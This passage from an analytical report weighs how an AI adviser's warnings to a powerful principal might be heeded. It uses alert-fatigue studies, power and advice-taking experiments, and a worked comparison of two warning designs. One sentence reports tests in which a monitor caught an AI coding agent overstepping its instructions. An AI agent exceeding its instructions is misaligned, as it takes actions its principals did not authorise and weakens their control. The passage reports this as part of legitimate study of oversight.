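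A drug-interaction check looks up two names in a table, while an AI system could read the contracts, correspondence and accounts before warning anyone. That should prevent many false alarms of the kind that hospitals could have avoided by checking their own records. The warnings would also be worded differently each time, which might slow habituation, as changing designs did in Vance and colleagues' phone experiment. But an AI system's false alarms could vary so much that the principal never learned which ones to skip, whereas a doctor can learn that the itching alert for opioids is nearly always wrong.

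Finally, the system may have information the principal lacks. Prescribers at Sanford Health heeded nearly all the painkiller alerts for patients new to such drugs, so people seem to listen when a warning tells them something new. This suggests the executive would welcome learning about the union agreement, but she may have settled the matter with the union by phone that morning. An AI system can use only what someone has recorded, just as a drug check relies on a medication list that may be out of date.

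### Does power make people ignore advice?

A principal also differs from most doctors in how much power she has, and psychologists have studied how power affects the use of advice. In a typical experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and may then revise her own. The *weight on advice* is how far she moves toward the adviser's estimate, as a share of the gap between the two. If she first guesses 100 pounds, the adviser says 160 and she settles on 118, the weight is 18/60, or 30%. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way toward advisers when the descriptions suggested low quality, and 48% when they suggested high quality.

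*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) tested whether power makes people give less weight to advice. In one experiment, 254 adults guessed the value of the coins in three photographed jars. The high-power group then wrote about a time when they had power over someone, the low-power group about a time when someone had power over them, and the control group about their recent meals. Everyone then saw a supposed peer's estimates, which were correct to the nearest dollar. The weight on advice was 19% in the high-power group, 28% in the low-power group and 26% in the control group.

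In another experiment, 126 students estimated the tuition fees of seven universities and saw real estimates, good and bad, from earlier students. The high-power group gave these estimates a weight of 19% and the low-power group 25%. After the advice, the high-power group's estimates were off by an average of $10,015 and the low-power group's by $8,748, though this gap could be chance (p = 0.086). Before the advice, the groups were about equally accurate, but the high-power group was more confident, which See and colleagues think explains why it took less advice.

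The effect was weaker at work. See and colleagues surveyed 208 people who were about to start business school, most of them still in full-time jobs, and asked coworkers to rate how open each was to advice. The simple correlation between power and openness was −0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this size. A significant link appeared only after the researchers controlled for gender, length of acquaintance and whether coworkers considered the person a good leader. Even then, the least and most powerful differed by about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale. Coworkers rated the people they considered good leaders as much more open to advice, so power does not necessarily make someone a poor listener.

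Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, reported much larger effects with a similar method. In their first experiment, with 107 students, the high-power group completely ignored the advice on 65.6% of their estimates, the control group on 34.2% and the low-power group on 25.7%. In the next experiment, even when participants learned that the adviser had practiced the task with feedback, the high-power group ignored the advice 75.5% of the time, compared with 9.4% for the low-power group.

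Tost and colleagues suggest that powerful people feel they are competing with an expert adviser. In their last experiment, all 202 participants wrote about having power and guessed strangers' weights. Those with an adviser from the top 5% of performers ignored the advice on 38.7% of their estimates if they expected to compete with the adviser later, and on 15.1% if they expected to cooperate. If that result is sound, a warning presented as help with the principal's own goal might work better than one that reads like a rival's judgment, but this is an inference from a weight-guessing task.

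These results warrant particular caution. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino’s Research* describes Many Co-Authors, a project led by some of Gino's co-authors to help address concerns about the studies she led. The project publishes co-authors' unvetted accounts of who collected the data for each joint paper, and it lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four of these experiments. The entry does not show that anything is wrong with them, but See and colleagues' paper is a safer guide to the size of the effect. With the same kind of coin-jar task, See and colleagues found a gap of nine percentage points in the weight given to advice, while Tost and colleagues found a gap of 49 points.

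Both papers' experiments made people feel powerful by asking them to recall a time they had power, and research using this method has a mixed record. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate an earlier finding that power makes people worse at taking another person's perspective, and that attempt failed. In four experiments, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues found in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that the effects of recalling power shrank or reversed when people found the episode hard to recall. That might explain some failed replications, but it also means the same instruction can have opposite effects on different people.

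The executive in the example has power all day, while participants in the experiments recalled having it during a few minutes of writing. Her power could affect her more than the writing affected them, or less if she is used to it. The participants were also asked for numbers, and none had to give up a plan they had already announced. At most, it seems safe to infer that powerful principals would heed warnings somewhat less often than other people.

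### Do experts discount advice from algorithms?

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) mostly found that people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm, which is evidence against the worry that a principal might dismiss a warning because it comes from a machine. When 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, they moved 45% of the way toward a figure labeled as an algorithm's and 30% of the way toward the same figure labeled as the average of other people's guesses.

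The preference was weaker when people compared the algorithm with themselves. In an experiment with 403 people, 88% chose to base a bonus on an algorithm's estimate instead of another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. A warning always opposes something the principal has decided, which suggests the lower figure is the better guide.

Logg and colleagues then compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals who worked on US national security. Both groups estimated a person's weight and made three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the professionals' forecasts were less accurate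 than the public's when it came from an algorithm.

This suggests that experience makes people discount advice in general, whether or not it comes from a machine. But 67 of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the public, and women took more advice than men in two of See and colleagues' studies. Three forecasts are also a small sample for judging accuracy, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them. It gave a 12% chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016, and one did on December 29.

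Nobody in Logg and colleagues' experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake beforehand. They cite earlier work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people who had seen an algorithm err became less willing to use it, even though it was more accurate than they were. This suggests that a principal might trust an AI system's first warnings and lose that trust after a few false alarms. Other evidence casts doubt on even that initial trust. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* summarizes a meta-analysis in which people generally preferred human advice when they had to act on it. It is therefore hard to infer whether a principal would listen to an AI system more or less than to a human adviser.

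Doctors who ignore a drug alert often have more information about the patient than the software does, so ignoring the alert may do no harm. Ignoring advice makes the decision worse when the adviser has better information, as the algorithm did for most of these forecasts.

### A worked example: 200 decisions a week

Suppose, using invented figures, that a principal gives an AI system 200 instructions a week, two of which are serious mistakes. Design A warns about 40 instructions, including both mistakes, and she heeds 10% of the warranted warnings, so it prevents 2 × 10% = 0.2 mistakes a week. Design B warns about four instructions, including an average of 1.5 of the two mistakes, and she heeds half of the warranted warnings. It prevents 1.5 × 50% = 0.75 mistakes a week, almost four times as many, even though it fails to flag a quarter of the serious mistakes.

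For Design A to match that, she would have to heed 37.5% of its warranted warnings (0.75 ÷ 2). That seems unlikely when 38 of every 40 warnings are false alarms. A 50% rate is optimistic for Design B but within the range that hospitals have achieved with selective alerts. Clinicians in the Boston practices that Shah and colleagues studied accepted 67% of the few alerts that interrupted them.

Design B's accuracy is also plausible, at least for simple tasks. It catches 75% of the mistakes and wrongly flags about 1.3% of the sound instructions. In Anthropic's own tests, auto mode caught 83% of the cases where Claude Code had overstepped its instructions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Judging whether a layoff is a mistake is much harder than judging whether a command will delete files, so an AI adviser would presumably do worse than auto mode.

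The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Mistakes averted by A per week | Mistakes averted by B per week |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Design B catches only one of the two mistakes | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Power lowers both heed rates by a third | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| She heeds the same share of warnings as are warranted | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Fewer warnings raise heeding only as much as they did at Brigham and Women's Hospital | 0.20 | 0.45 |
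| Fewer warnings don't raise heeding at all | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The row about power uses See and colleagues' coin-jar result, in which the high-power group gave advice about a third less weight than the low-power group did. The next row assumes probability matching, meaning that people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, as most of the students did in Bliss and colleagues' study.

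The Brigham row extrapolates from a hospital where acceptance of the most severe interaction alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, a factor of 1.4, when it halved its interruptive ones. Going from 40 warnings to four takes a little more than three halvings. If each halving raised the share of warnings heeded by the same factor, that share would rise from 10% to about 30%, and Design B would avert 1.5 × 30% = 0.45 mistakes. Extending one hospital's result this far is speculative, but Design B still averts more than twice as many mistakes as the other design.

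Only the last row favors Design A. There, she heeds 10% of warranted warnings however many she gets, so the design that catches more mistakes does better. To do better than Design A, Design B needs a heed rate of just over 13%, a third higher than Design A's. The case for fewer warnings therefore depends on the claim that volume affects attention, which the medical evidence supports only moderately.

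The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Each week, Design A averts about 0.05 mistakes that Design B misses, while Design B averts 0.6 more of the mistakes that both catch. Design A would do better only if the mistakes Design B misses were more than 12 times as harmful as the others. That could happen if Design B caught most routine errors but missed a rare catastrophe.

Counting false alarms widens the gap between the designs. If the principal heeds false alarms as often as warranted warnings, she abandons 3.8 sound instructions a week with Design A and 1.25 with Design B. At two minutes per warning, she spends 80 minutes a week on Design A's warnings and eight on Design B's. If that time annoyed her enough to switch Design A off after 10 weeks, it would avert two mistakes that year, compared with 39 for Design B.

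### Predictions that a trial could refute

Most of the tests in the table need mistakes already known to the researchers, because a principal's real mistakes may take years to discover. An assistant could put a known error into a draft instruction that the system would never carry out, much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command.

| Design choice | Prediction (inference) | Result that would refute it |
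|---|---|---|
| Volume | Principals who get four warnings a week heed more of the warranted ones than principals who get 40 | Both groups heed warnings about the same planted mistakes equally often |
| Tiers | Interrupting only for the top level raises heeding, but the top level grows unless someone caps it | Heeding doesn't rise, or an uncapped top level stays the same size for a year |
| Visible reasons | A written reason that colleagues can read prevents more mistakes than a private one | Principals override warnings about planted mistakes as often in both cases |
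| Hard stops | A block prevents more mistakes than a soft stop but delays some urgent, sound instructions | Blocked principals get as many planted mistakes carried out by another route as others do by overriding, or no urgent instruction suffers a delay |
| Hassle | A delay that contains no information makes principals drop some instructions, mostly minor ones | They drop no more instructions than without the delay, or drop important ones just as often |
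| Removal | Most of the benefit disappears within a year after the warnings stop | A year later, they still avoid almost as many mistakes as they did with the warnings |

### Fewer warnings and fewer interruptions

The Brigham result is the best support for the prediction about volume, because it compares acceptance of alerts at the same severity level. Ancker and colleagues' reminder data also support it, though less firmly. The prediction could still be wrong, because removing thousands of noncritical alerts elsewhere did not significantly change what physicians prescribed. Those physicians may have been ignoring alerts because they disagreed with them. If a principal dismisses warnings because she is sure of her plans, cutting them from 40 to four would not make her more likely to heed them.

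A fairly small trial could settle the matter if the effect were large. By the usual formula, researchers would need about 20 planted mistakes in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result if heeding rose from 10% to 50%. They would need about 1,450 in each group if it rose only to 13.3%, just enough for Design B to break even. A small trial that found no difference would therefore not rule out an effect of volume.

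At the two Boston hospitals, doctors complied with alerts almost three times as often when they were tiered by severity as when they were not. However, Leuven's doctors overrode most alerts even in the top tier, because the software often misjudged when the danger was real. An AI system could sort its warnings by how likely they are to be right as well as by how bad the outcome would be.

Incentives are the main basis for predicting that the top level will grow. A developer would face hard questions if its system put a disastrous instruction in a silent level, but nobody would complain about one more interruption. A fixed allowance, such as five interruptions a week, would force the system to rank its warnings. But a principal who planned several terrible decisions in one day might use up the week's allowance that day.

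### The cost of an override

The prediction about visible reasons is based on Meeker and colleagues' antibiotic trial, in which such reasons reduced inappropriate prescribing. The reasons required in the Philadelphia painkiller trial showed no such benefit.

The strongest reason to doubt that requiring a written justification would work on executives is that Meeker's clinicians mostly knew the antibiotic was useless, so they had no good reason to give. An executive who believes in her plan can justify it easily, and See and colleagues' results suggest that power would make her more confident. An official might also have to keep her reasons secret. The requirement seems more likely to work for mistakes that a principal would be embarrassed to defend, such as skipping a legal requirement to save time.

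Hard stops have the largest measured effect and the clearest record of harm. The nearly hard stop for warfarin and Bactrim produced the desired response about 57% of the time, but four patients had treatment delayed or missed. For an AI adviser, the benefit of a block over a soft stop depends on how often people heed the soft stop. If a block raised the share of warnings heeded in Design B from 50% to 57%, it would avert about 0.1 more mistakes a week and hold up two or three sound instructions. If the soft stop achieved only 10%, the block would avert about 0.7 more mistakes a week.

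An executive can get around a block by telling someone else to send the layoff notices, while a doctor in Philadelphia had no easy way around it except to phone the pharmacy. Blocks are also objectionable in principle because they let software overrule an elected official or a commander who has to answer for the decision. That objection is weaker if a person, such as the company's chief lawyer, can lift the block within minutes. Strom's advice to use such blocks extremely judiciously seems to apply at least as strongly here.

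The prediction about hassle rests on evidence from Kentucky, where Alpert and colleagues attributed most of the fall in opioid prescribing to the effort of checking the database. A similar test of an AI system would add the same short wait to some instructions it had no warning about. If principals dropped some of those instructions, the wait alone would be the cause.

However, senior people can delegate the extra effort. Doctors had to search the database or have staff do it, and an executive could have her assistant click through every warning, so that she neither waited nor read them. If that were common, adding effort would change only who dismissed the warnings. Kentucky's doctors also seem to have kept prescribing for patients with fractures and given up on weaker cases. An executive would not sort her ideas as well if her weakest ones were also her favorites.

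### After the warnings stop

The clinicians in Meeker's study lost most of their advantage over the control group within a year after the prompts to give written reasons ended. This suggests that a company that gave its executives an AI adviser for 18 months and then withdrew it would keep little of the benefit.

The result could plausibly be better or worse. The antibiotic prompts told clinicians something they already knew, while a warning that explained why a type of contract is risky might teach the principal to spot the risk herself. But she might instead stop checking contracts because the system did it for her, as Mitchell and colleagues fear, and then make more mistakes than before she had it. A trial would need to include a group that never had the warnings to distinguish these outcomes.

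### An ignored warning as a record

The calculation counts a warning as useless if the principal overrides it. That may be too strict, because the warning also creates a record that she knew of the danger. A board could use that record to question her, a court could use it as evidence, and the developer could use it to correct the system's errors. Knowing that the record existed might also make her more careful, even though the log would show only overrides.

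Medicine offers some support for this. At Leuven, the alerts did not stop doctors from prescribing two anticoagulants to 88 patients, but pharmacists found those patients through the logged overrides.

On this measure Design A has an advantage, because it records about 104 mistakes a year and Design B about 78. But someone has to find those mistakes among the warnings, and Design A produces 2,080 warnings a year, or 20 for each real mistake, while Design B produces 208, or fewer than three for each. A board would need someone with the time and access that Leuven's pharmacists had, and it would have to act before the notices went out or the contract took effect.

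An AI system could keep the better record without the extra interruptions by logging all 40 concerns and showing the principal only four. But the log would not prove that she had seen the other 36, so it would be of little use for holding her responsible. Anyone who wanted that proof would press for all 40 warnings to appear on her screen. Similarly, alerts related to regulation or compliance caused about half of the interruptions at the Mayo Clinic. If all 40 appeared, she could be blamed for dangers she had no realistic chance of noticing, as Gaube and colleagues warn about human oversight generally.
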